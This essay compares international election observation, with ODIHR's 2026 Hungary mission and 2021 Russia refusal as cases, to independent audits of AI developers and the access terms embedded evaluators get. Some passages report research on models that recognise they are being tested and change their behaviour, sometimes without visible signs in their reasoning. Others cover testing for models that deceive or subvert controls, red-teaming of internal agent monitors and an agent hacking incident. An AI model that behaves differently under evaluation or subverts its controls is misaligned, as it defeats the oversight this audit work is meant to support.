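# What independent AI behaviour audits can learn from international election observation

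## What do election observers and AI auditors do, and why compare them?

In international election observation, foreign or intergovernmental organisations systematically gather information on an election, analyse it impartially and publish a judgement. The team an organisation sends to an election is called a mission. Its members stand outside the process and, as Maley wrote in *International Election Observation* (2014), have "absolutely no right to intervene in it". Nonpartisan organisations from the country holding the election do similar work, called citizen observation.

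In an AI behaviour audit, an outside evaluator, or auditor, examines what an AI system does in tests or in real use and judges it against stated criteria. The developer is the company that trains and deploys the system.

Election observers and AI auditors both depend on the government or developer they are examining, which decides whether to let them in and controls much of what they see. The public cannot repeat their inspections to check the findings. Election observers have had about forty years of organised practice in coping with these problems, including some embarrassing failures, while AI auditors have had a few years. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that auditors still have no agreed standard for a rigorous audit.

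Hardly anyone has published a direct comparison of election observation and AI auditing. The facts below about elections come from election sources, and those about audits come from AI sources. The parallels between them are largely new inferences and don't represent the views of any election body or AI evaluator.

### One mission, from invitation to final report

Hungary held parliamentary elections on 12 April 2026. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party, which had governed since 2010, faced a new opposition party, TISZA. The Hungarian authorities invited the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), which observes elections for the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). They had little room to refuse. According to ACE Project's *Election Observation*, part of an online reference work on elections, the member states agreed on a standing invitation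 to observers in 1990, though each host still issues a formal one.

From 15 to 19 December 2025, two ODIHR advisers and one from the OSCE's parliamentary assembly met officials, political parties, journalists and civil society groups to work out whether to observe the election and on what scale. Everyone they met welcomed observation. State officials expected observers to show that the system worked, while others worried about vote buying and intimidation, particularly in poor and small municipalities. ODIHR (2026) recommended a full mission and planned to ask OSCE states for 18 long-term and 200 short-term observers.

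The mission opened on 26 February, just over six weeks before the vote. It had a core team of 15 in Budapest and 18 long-term observers, who worked from eight locations around the country from 7 March (ODIHR, *Interim Report*, 2026). The core team consists of specialists who run the mission and write its reports. On an ODIHR mission it normally includes legal, political, media and statistical analysts (ACE Project, *The Structure of International Election Observation Missions*). Long-term observers usually work in pairs of mixed nationality. They meet candidates, regional election officials, activists and security personnel, and send in a written analysis every week. Serious manipulation tends to happen early. Maley quotes F. Clifton White's remark that "only an amateur steals an election on polling day". Much of a mission's effort therefore goes into the weeks before the vote.

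ODIHR published cautious interim findings on 27 March, sixteen days before the vote. On the most sensitive matter, the merging of state messages with the ruling party's campaign, it reported that many of the people it had met were concerned, but it did not yet give its own judgement. It also reported some firm figures, for example that the National Election Commission had considered over 100 cases by 24 March and refused to admit half of them on formal grounds.

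Short-term observers arrive for a week or two around election day. They train with the core team, then visit polling stations with a checklist, typically staying about half an hour in each. Hungary had 10,047 polling station commissions, so 200 observers could see only part of the voting. In the stations they visited, they rated voting positively 99 per cent of the time. They also saw several people in a booth together, in what the mission called a statistically significant number of cases. In 20 per cent of the stations visited, voters with physical disabilities could not get in unaided.

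On 13 April, the day after the vote, ODIHR presented a preliminary statement with delegations from the parliamentary assemblies of the OSCE and the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe's assembly, PACE, acknowledged that its delegation had benefited from ODIHR's long-term observation and its legal and media analysis. The International Election Observation Mission's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) praised the technical running of the election but concluded that there was "no level playing field" because of problems outside the polling stations, namely the misuse of public office, biased media coverage and weak rules on campaign money.

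TISZA still won 141 of the 199 seats, ending 16 years of Fidesz rule (Political Capital, *Hungarian Citizen Election Report*, 2026). Its victory did not contradict the observers' finding that the election was tilted against it, because a mission judges the process, not the result. The mission left on 22 April, and on 30 November ODIHR (2026) released a final report with the same central finding and a set of recommendations, including an independent body to draw constituency boundaries and an explicit ban on using state resources in campaigns. OSCE states have formally committed to following up such recommendations promptly, and ODIHR keeps a public database of whether they do.

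Hungarian law allowed parties and international organisations to send election observers but made no provision for nonpartisan citizen groups. Civil society organisations told ODIHR in December that many of their people would register under a party's name instead. EPDE's *Hungary* (2026) reports that four other international groups that came for the election called for reform on this point. In Armenia, which voted two months after Hungary, citizen observers did have access. Akanates Observation Mission's *Reference on the Voting Day Processes* (2026) describes 520 observers who followed the whole day's voting at 260 polling stations, a random sample covering 13 per cent of the country's total. International missions rarely have enough observers for that, though they are more removed from local politics and spend more weeks on legal and political analysis. Citizen groups can send more people,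 at a lower cost per observer.

### How observation grew

The United Nations (UN) started observing and supervising votes after the Second World War, mostly in territories on their way to independence. Its report on a 1956 referendum in British Togoland introduced the phrase "free and fair" to election observation. Two years later, the UN sent 21 observers to elections in French Togoland. The Organization of American States (OAS) sent its first mission to Costa Rica in 1962. According to ACE Project, neither body emphasized its neutrality in those years, and the OAS spoke openly of giving "moral support" to democracy. Governments also sent their own official delegations, often as a diplomatic courtesy to the host.

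The first handbook for election observers came out in 1984. Larry Garber wrote it for the International Human Rights Law Group, with money from the United States' aid agency, after observers had contradicted one another over elections in Zimbabwe-Rhodesia in 1979 and El Salvador in 1982. Garber blamed political agendas and differing methods. His handbook set out criteria for deciding where to observe, how long to stay and what to report, and included sample checklists.

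Two elections then showed that observers could expose fraud. In the Philippines in 1986, a citizens' movement called NAMFREL fielded 500,000 volunteers and used a quick count, an independent estimate of the result from a sample of polling stations, to expose fraud by the Marcos government. In Panama in 1989, General Manuel Noriega wanted to admit only a symbolic delegation of former US presidents Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford, Rosalynn Carter and three staff. Jimmy Carter threatened to stay away unless the government accepted a larger, professional mission. The mission went in and, based on another quick count, denounced the official result as false.

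Election observation spread quickly after 1989. Observers attended 30 per cent of elections that year and 46 per cent in 1991, according to figures from the political scientist Judith Kelley, cited by ACE Project. Kelley argues that even cheating governments began to invite observers because refusing looked like an admission of cheating. The quality of observation did not keep up with this growth. Nicaragua hosted 80 international groups in 1996, and the scholar Thomas Carothers dismissed many such newcomers as "dabblers". After missions to Zimbabwe publicly reached conflicting verdicts in 2000, the leading organisations began work on what became the 2005 Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, which 55 organisations have since endorsed.

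The largest missions today come from ODIHR and the European Union. ODIHR describes its typical mission as about 12 core team members, several dozen long-term observers and several hundred short-term ones, so the Hungarian mission was fairly small. A member of the European Parliament leads each EU mission. The OAS staffs its core teams mainly with its own specialists, and the African Union has observed elections since 1989, when its predecessor worked alongside the UN in Namibia. Two American nongovernmental organisations are important as much for their methods as for their numbers. The Carter Center prefers at least three months of long-term observation, and the National Democratic Institute (NDI) has trained citizen groups in quick counts since the 1990s.

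Unlike the Hungarian mission, some missions send no short-term observers, and some consist of half a dozen experts who stay for ten days. The Declaration allows this if, as ACE Project explains, a limited mission draws no conclusions about parts of the process it did not observe. AI evaluators could use the same rule, because very different kinds of work are called audits.

### What an AI behaviour audit examines

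The most familiar kind of audit is a model test, in which an evaluator sets tasks, records what the model does and scores it. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, publishes "time horizons", which express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Tests can probe dangerous situations before they arise in the world. They are also staged, so they have no close counterpart in election observation, where missions don't judge a country by a rehearsal.

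Sampling real use means drawing sessions from a system's actual traffic and examining how it treated its users. It is the closest equivalent to visiting a polling station. Specialists disagree about its value. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that test environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behaviour without the model detecting them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, objected that random samples of past interactions do not help anyone anticipate new problems. Both can be right, because Chiodo wants an accurate picture of present behaviour and Steinhardt wants warning of future problems. Auditors can also investigate a single incident. METR has examined how AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing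 platform Hugging Face. Such an inquiry can explain one episode in detail but does not show how common such episodes are.

Evaluators who assess the company rather than the model examine its monitoring, its internal use of AI and whether it keeps its promises. In 2026 METR assessed how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It has also "red-teamed" (attacked to find weak points) the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents.

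The Hungarian election is a good argument for keeping these apart. A mission that visited only polling stations would have reported a score of 99 per cent and missed nearly everything that mattered. Similarly, an auditor who samples a developer's sessions and finds almost all of them harmless has learned little about whether the company keeps its safety commitments or what it does with unreleased models.

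AI evaluators are a mixed group in late 2026. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it model access and free usage. Apollo Research, founded in London, is best known for testing whether models deceive or pursue hidden aims. Transluce studies, among other things, how models treat different users. Governments have their own bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. METR is partnering with the first and gives technical assistance to the second. Consultancies and individual academics also audit AI. Chiodo, who claims to have done around 30 company audits, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which few organisations of this size could provide.

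### Where the two activities correspond

| In an election | In an AI audit | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Host government | Developer | Close on access: both can admit outsiders or keep them out. |
| Election law and international commitments | Safety commitments and AI law | Partial. States sign treaties with other states; developers write many of their commitments themselves and can revise them. |
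| Polling stations | AI sessions | Partial. Polling stations have addresses and officials can list them; the developer alone holds the full log of sessions, many of them private. |
| Voters | Affected public, including people who never use the system | Weak. Voters can remove a government. The public has no such power over a developer. |
| Opposition parties | Rival parties with a right to watch | Mostly missing. Competitors can test a released model as customers but cannot demand entry. |
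| Citizen observers | Independent researchers, journalists and users | Partial. They need no invitation to study released models, but they cannot reach internal ones. |

The gap in the fifth row is easy to underrate. Hungarian parties with national lists could put their own people in polling stations, and candidates and voters could take complaints to the election commission. International observers spent weeks listening to people who had a motive to find fault and some legal means of doing so. An AI auditor working inside a developer mainly meets employees. Some may be critical, but none has the standing of an opposition party, so the auditor depends more on what the developer chooses to show.

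Three further differences will limit how much AI auditors can borrow, the first of which is trade secrecy. According to ACE Project, the Declaration's conditions require that observers have access to all voting technology without having to sign nondisclosure agreements about it. No developer is likely to accept that for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The refusal is partly reasonable, since someone could use leaked weights to cause harm. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to embed outside evaluators in the company with the right to publish, but even this generous offer allowed the company to redact proprietary and security-sensitive material.

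AI audits also go out of date faster than election reports. Hungary elects its parliament every four years, so a final report published seven months after the vote still leaves years to act on it. Developers replace their models within months, so an audit on ODIHR's timetable could easily describe a system that its developer has already retired. This is one reason to assess the company as well as the model, because the company's practices probably last longer.

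An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and change the behaviour the auditor came to measure, a problem with no real precedent in election observation. Polling officials may well behave better while an observer is in the room, but the ballots already in the box stay the same. Transluce found in August 2026 that models adapted to the identity of the person they appeared to be talking to, even when the task stayed the same. The effects were small on average, though answers to supposed AI lab employees tended to be more cautious. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Steinhardt told Krywko that this sign is no longer visible in newer models.

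## How did rival observer organisations agree on shared principles?

Observer missions contradicted one another over Zimbabwe's election in 2000. Their organisations later agreed on how observers should work, which was easier than agreeing on what counts as an acceptable election. The *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005) sets out these working principles and leaves each mission to reach its own verdict.

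Reaching a consensus text took four years. According to the acknowledgements printed with the Declaration, NDI and the UN's Electoral Assistance Division began informal talks in 2001, with one meeting at the UN in New York and another in Washington, which NDI hosted with the OAS. In October 2003, the UN division, NDI and The Carter Center formed a joint secretariat and opened the formal phase in Atlanta. The European Commission hosted the next meeting, in Brussels in September 2004. The secretariat had seven members, and Patrick Merloe of NDI was the lead drafter. He and his colleagues drew heavily on documents that observer organisations already used. More than 20 organisations took part, and many sent comments. In July 2005, the secretariat offered them the consensus text to endorse.

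The endorsers commemorated the shared principles at the UN on 27 October 2005. The list of endorsers from 24 October has 23 names, including the African Union, the OAS, ODIHR and the European Commission. It also includes an association of electoral administrators from the Pacific, Australia and New Zealand, so at least one endorser represented people whose work observers examine. The list has since more than doubled.

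### Terms that rivals could accept

Paragraph 24 describes the Declaration as a technical document that needs no action by an endorser's assembly, council or board. This probably mattered a great deal to an organisation like the African Union, whose member governments hold the elections that it observes. Its officials could endorse the text without a vote that an uneasy government might try to block, but this meant that the governments themselves promised nothing.

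Endorsement also stayed open to any other intergovernmental organisation or international NGO, which can join by recording its endorsement with the UN division. Under paragraph 23, even a government's own delegation can accept the rules for a single election.

The organisations did not have to give up their preferred methods to agree. In paragraph 19, the endorsers recognise "a variety of credible methodologies" and promise to share their approaches and harmonise them "as appropriate". NDI could keep promoting quick counts and ODIHR could keep sending legal and media analysts, without either conceding that the other's method was better.

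Paragraph 18 is looser still. Endorsers commit to judging elections by a statement of established principles and to disclosing which principles and methods they use, but the Declaration doesn't prescribe one statement for all of them. Two endorsers can therefore watch the same election and disagree in public, but readers can find out whether they judged it by different principles.

### What endorsers take on

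Paragraph 4 of the Declaration defines observation as covering the laws, processes and institutions behind an election, as well as the wider political environment. It holds observers' conclusions to "the highest standards for accuracy of information and impartiality of analysis". Paragraph 19 adds that a mission must be large enough, and stay long enough, to judge every critical part of the process, so a delegation that only visits a few polling stations and holds a press conference does not qualify.

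Paragraph 5 contains the exception for limited missions. A team that looks only at voter registration or voting machines, for example, must keep its conclusions to that subject and state publicly that they are limited. All missions must avoid giving too much weight to election day.

Paragraph 22 deals with missions that cannot follow the rules. Endorsers promise to make "every effort" to comply. If an organisation finds it necessary to depart from a term to observe in keeping with the Declaration's spirit, it must explain this in its public statements and be ready to answer other endorsers' questions. For example, if an invitation arrived too late for a mission to watch the registration of candidates, the organisation could still go, provided it told the public what it had missed and why it went anyway. This resembles the "comply or explain" rule in some countries' codes for company boards.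 The weakness of paragraph 22 is that each organisation decides for itself whether it has departed from the text, and only its peers are entitled to question it.

The same document contains the conditions that a host must accept, and a Code of Conduct that each observer signs.

The Declaration has no entry test. The UN division records endorsements, but the text gives it no power to refuse one, and there is no procedure for checking endorsers' work or expelling them. An organisation with poor methods can sign and then advertise its endorsement, which is a danger when governments can choose whom to invite. Endorsers meet about once a year to discuss how they apply the principles. These meetings are an obvious place to ask the questions that paragraph 22 allows, but they are working conferences with no power to punish anyone.

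Only international bodies can endorse the 2005 text, so citizen observers could not. But it does require missions to consult credible citizen groups and report on whether they can work freely, as ODIHR did in Hungary. In April 2012, citizen groups launched their own declaration at the UN, through the Global Network of Domestic Election Monitors. It has a code of conduct and is based on the right of citizens to take part in their country's public affairs. At least on paper, that is a stronger basis for observing than an invitation. Independent AI researchers who study released models have no such basis for their work. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a legal "safe harbour".

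### Shared principles for AI evaluators

In November 2024, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues wrote in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that no standards existed to promote the quality or legitimacy of evaluations of general-purpose AI. On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published the closest equivalent to the Declaration, AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The Forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

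AEF-1 is a set of conditions for a single evaluation, with a checklist. Adan and colleagues group the conditions under access, resources, analytic autonomy and methodological transparency. The evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally also examine its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough time, enough computing power to explore beyond a fixed test, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes a further condition, that the system's provider "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Evaluators are also asked to disclose conflicts of interest.

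AEF-1 has few adopters so far. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, cites work by Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early adoption. Two of those three helped to produce the standard. More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the letter as individuals. They were endorsing its five conditions for embedded evaluators, not AEF-1 itself. Unlike the 23 organisations in 2005, no organisation took on a duty through the letter.

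Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator already has enough access to carry out an assessment, and does not cover whether that access will last. An evaluator could therefore meet every condition in the standard and lose its access a month later. When Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects, they found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access behind them had at most partial independence.

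Several other texts cover some of the same ground:

- The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, set out practices among its member firms for using outside assessments "where appropriate".
- A network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union issued a best-practice document in July 2026. NAAIMES (2026), as the network abbreviates its name, wants internationally recognised ways of measuring advanced AI.
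- Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) deal with one danger, models that covertly work against their developers. Evaluators would try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. Apollo calls its principles "a minimal starting point".
- Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) has a developer's own list of what evaluators need, which includes expertise and holding no equity in the company they evaluate.

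Observer organisations also had many separate handbooks in 2001, but they had the UN, which could invite everyone and had no mission of its own to defend in most of the disputed elections. The AI field has no similar convenor. Transluce publishes evaluations itself, and the Frontier Model Forum belongs to the developers. The governments' network looks like the best candidate, but its members don't yet take part on equal terms. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading its three published joint testing exercises also ran the models, while Kenya, the only African member, progressed from annotating data to designing tasks but has no documented record of running a model. The observers' 2003 secretariat was hardly balanced either, with two American organisations and much Western money. But the first endorsers included African, Asian, Latin American and Pacific bodies, which made the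 principles harder to dismiss as Western.

The governments' network also faces the question that paragraph 19 settled for observers. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that participants in its discussions left open what evaluators should publish and how flexible a common report template should be, given how much evaluations vary. Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and method, while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. Under the observers' approach, evaluators could use different methods but would all have to describe them. That seems right for AI at this stage, since nobody yet knows which methods are best, though readers will have to wait longer before they can compare one audit with another.

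### The two texts side by side

| Matter | Declaration of Principles | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes it on | An organisation, for all its missions | An evaluator, for one evaluation at a time |
| Methods | Several allowed; endorsers must be open about theirs (18, 19) | Methodological transparency |
| Control of the work | The host must not interfere with activities or public statements (12) | The evaluator controls scope, methods and presentation |
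| Conflicts of interest | No observers whose conflicts would impair their accuracy or impartiality (6) | No control by the provider; disclosure of other conflicts |
| Departures | Explain in public and answer other endorsers' questions (22) | Answers on the checklist |
| Who checks | Nobody; peers may ask questions | Evaluators complete the checklist themselves |

The difference in the top row matters most in practice. An endorsement of the Declaration covers a whole organisation, so someone reading one mission's report learns little from it about that mission. An AEF-1 checklist covers the specific report it is attached to. But an evaluator can attach the checklist when the answers look good and leave it out when they are awkward. AI evaluators could close this gap by borrowing the observers' idea of an organisation-wide commitment. Each organisation would pledge to attach a checklist to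 every audit it publishes and to explain every condition it failed to meet.

Adan and colleagues list no obvious counterpart to the limited-mission rule in paragraph 5, although a narrow test of one model can meet all their conditions on access, time and autonomy.

### Does an unenforced text change anything?

There are good reasons to doubt that the Declaration changed how observer organisations behave. It drew on what serious organisations already had in writing, so ODIHR's careful conduct in Hungary is poor evidence that the Declaration changed ODIHR. Careless organisations can sign it without changing what they do. Because the Declaration created no public register of departures from its principles, outsiders cannot easily count how often endorsers have explained a departure, or how often they should have but didn't.

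Some evidence from AEF-1's first year supports the doubters. Evaluators must state on its checklist whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman points out that the truthful answer can be no for somebody who resigned last month or has a job offer pending. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, and the answer on the checklist was still no. A person who had recently left OpenAI worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not show this either. The clause on control mentions only the provider of the system under evaluation, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed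 any equity stake.

Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic, and these examples show relationships but not that any findings were altered. His evidence for the job talks is METR's own disclosures page, and because the standard was written down, he could identify exactly which checklist question had failed to catch them. The Forum could fix that question quickly. Its September letter already goes further on control, saying that embedded evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which covers competitors as well as the company under examination.

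Evaluators have less power over the developers. Three of the letter's five conditions begin with what "frontier AI companies should" do, but no company has to comply. The clearest example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, which is very close to what an observer should do under paragraph 22. But METR could do this because its terms with Anthropic gave it the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. An evaluator with a worse contract might have had to publish the same conclusions without disclosing that evidence had been removed.

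A common text could help here even with no enforcement, if enough good evaluators refused to work without that right. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which included an AEF-1 checklist, called for clearer standards than that pilot had achieved on what developers should disclose to the assessor and the public.

The alternative to agreeing on shared principles is to have a central body decide who can act as an evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would license and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims now rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors of their choice. Brundage (2026) says that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Many of the rules in those fields are legally binding.

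Election observers had a reason to avoid licensing that AI evaluators mostly lack. Governments would normally issue the licences, and observers examine governments, so every host would have had a say over its critics. AI developers are private companies, so a government that licenses their auditors is not usually judging itself. The observers' concern would still apply if a government depended on a developer's models for its own work.

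## What access must a host grant, and when should observers refuse to go?

Election observers need the host's permission to work, but they don't need a licence from a central body. Paragraph 12 of the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* lists what a government must guarantee before an organisation sends a mission. The organisation may insist that the government put these guarantees in a signed memorandum. Under paragraph 13, the organisation may also make its visit conditional on acceptance by all the major political competitors.

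### What the host must guarantee

The host has to invite observers early enough for them to analyse every important part of the election. Officials decide who can stand before the last week of the campaign, so a mission that arrives that week can only read about those decisions.

Observers must have unimpeded access to every stage of the election and to all its technology, including the process for certifying electronic voting systems. The host cannot make them sign confidentiality agreements about technologies or election processes. Missions may not certify any technology as acceptable, presumably so that a government cannot advertise its voting machines as internationally approved.

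Observers must also be able to meet election officials at all levels, legislators, security officials, journalists and any organisation with an interest in a genuine election. The guarantee extends to parties that officials disqualified and parties that withdrew or boycotted the vote, because they include some of the people with the most to complain about.

The government has no say over who the observers are and cannot limit their number. It must accredit everyone the organisation selects, for the whole country, as long as they meet clear and reasonable requirements. Observers can then travel where they like and publish their findings without interference.

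The last guarantee is that no government authority may pressure, threaten or punish anyone who works for the mission or gives it information. This is probably the hardest guarantee for a mission to check, because a polling clerk who reports a stuffed ballot box could be punished after the observers have gone home.

### When to stay away

A government could grant all of this and still decide the election's outcome in advance. Under paragraph 11, which covers such cases, organisations should not send a mission where people are likely to think its presence legitimises "a clearly undemocratic electoral process". Any mission that is there should make public statements to prevent that impression. It is slightly awkward to advise organisations not to go and then advise missions on what to say there. The second instruction makes most sense if it applies to missions that go anyway, or that discover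 how bad things are after they arrive.

ODIHR carries out a needs assessment before deciding whether to observe an election, as it did in Hungary four months before the 2026 vote. Its 2021 assessment in Russia led it to refuse to send observers.

From 31 May to 4 June 2021, three ODIHR specialists and one from the OSCE's parliamentary assembly held meetings in Russia about the September election to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. State officials welcomed observation, and other people they met stressed the need for long-term observers across the country. Voting would last three days, which parties said made it harder to recruit their own observers, and seven regions with some 15.4 million voters would offer internet voting. Russian law allowed citizen observers only if a contestant, the media or an official civic chamber nominated them. ODIHR recommended a full mission with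 a core team of analysts, 80 long-term observers and 420 short-term observers.

Russia sent its invitation on 23 June. It later limited ODIHR to 50 observers and the parliamentary assembly to 10, citing the pandemic. According to the OSCE (2021), no Russian rule on entry or movement at the time seemed to prevent a full mission, and the authorities did not adequately explain why they needed the limits. On 4 August, both institutions announced they would not send observers. ODIHR's director, Matteo Mecacci, said the ability to decide the number of observers independently was "essential to all international observation".

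ODIHR refused to go because of the kind of interference that paragraph 12 rules out. It could point to two numbers that anyone could compare, so it did not have to declare the election undemocratic six weeks before the vote, which would have been a prediction that Russia could dispute.

Russia's representative at the OSCE replied the next day. In *Statement by Mr. Alexander Lukashevich, Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, Lukashevich (2021) argued that the member states had never approved ODIHR's methodology. They had committed in 1990 to invite observers "to the extent permitted by law", which in his view let each state regulate how many came. The limit applied to all foreign observers, and ODIHR's allocation was the largest. He also noted that ODIHR had recently written full reports on elections it covered with small teams. It had sent seven to ten people to each of four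 countries in 2020, including Poland and Romania, and fewer than 50 observers to the United States.

Fifty good people could still have learned a great deal about Russia's laws, media and campaign. In Hungary, 33 people did most of the work behind the mission's central finding. ODIHR could have called the Russian mission a limited one and restricted its conclusions accordingly. But ODIHR had itself chosen to send small teams elsewhere, whereas in Russia the host would have made that decision, after an assessment that called for ten times as many observers. Other governments would have noticed that imposing a limit worked.

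The refusal left Russian voters without an assessment that the OSCE had provided at every parliamentary election since 1993. With no ODIHR report to cite, the EU (2021) had to rely on "independent and reliable sources reporting serious violations" when it commented on the result. Lukashevich predicted that other foreign observers would eagerly take the empty places, and said that nobody could treat later comments by ODIHR as credible. According to *Individual observers at the 2021 Russian parliamentary election*, the Russian authorities now felt an even greater need for loyal, uncritical observers. PACE sent five representatives, one from each of its political groups, instead of its regular mission.

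Russia could not use ODIHR's presence to vouch for the election. A Russian senator told TASS (2021), the state news agency, that neither the presence nor the absence of ODIHR's observers could determine whether an election was legitimate. He was right, but the EU publicly blamed Russia's restrictions for the missing mission, and a small mission on Russia's terms would have made that criticism much harder to make. On balance the refusal looks justified, mainly because of its effect on later hosts, though it provided very little information about the election itself.

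### On what terms do evaluators enter AI developers?

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Election observers want access to every stage of an election for a similar reason.

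Access to Anthropic widened quickly in 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the company's internal report from August, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic also gave up its veto over publication.

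When Amodei promised this access, he compared it to that of supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". The objection is fair, since bank supervisors have legal authority. Gyges also writes that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, but this is harder to accept after METR's November report, which contained findings that nobody could have reached by testing a released model. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

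OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements that the company announced on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. Each evaluator gets what OpenAI considers necessary for a particular task:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
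- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run.
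- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. It can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw written reasoning.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of access terms. Transluce can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Similarly, an election observation mission that needed the host's permission to visit each polling station could do useful work, but the host would know where it was going and could keep it away from the worst places. Transluce's answer is to report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

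The table compares both developers' terms with the main conditions in paragraph 12.

| Condition | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Early invitation | Mostly met. Amodei promised ongoing access, which can cover models still in training. | Partly met. Evaluators can study models in training, but Transluce has six weeks and Apollo Research four months. |
| All stages and technologies | Mostly met. Tools are similar to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. | Partly met. OpenAI selects models, records and training runs for each task. |
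| No confidentiality agreements | Not met. METR must protect certain kinds of sensitive information. | Not met. Transluce also cannot publish results about unreleased models. |
| All relevant people | Mostly met. Anthropic describes embedded evaluators as able to speak directly to employees. | Not met. OpenAI pre-approves the employees with whom Apollo Research can speak freely. |
| Freedom of movement | Mostly met. The team works in the company's offices, on its equipment. | Partly met. Transluce works on site, but no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. |
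| No say over individual observers | Hard to judge. The team has six members, and Anthropic chooses which organisations to admit. | Not met. OpenAI must approve each embedded member of Transluce's staff. |
| Freedom to publish | Partly met. Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions. | Partly met. Transluce controls its report, subject to redactions. |

Anthropic's terms are clearly closer to the observers' standard, though a mission that applied paragraph 12 strictly would refuse both.

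OpenAI's restrictions on conversation are the most worrying. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people outside the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Anthropic agrees in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards. Even so, a worried employee is unlikely to approach an evaluator who must involve OpenAI before discussing the concern.

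Von Arx also objected to the lack of access to Slack, the messaging system where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Paragraph 12 would not clearly require such access. Observers can interview a minister but have no right to read the cabinet's messages. They can manage without them because much of an election happens in public, in polling stations and at rallies. Almost none of an AI model's training happens in public, so evaluators have a stronger case than observers for reading internal messages.

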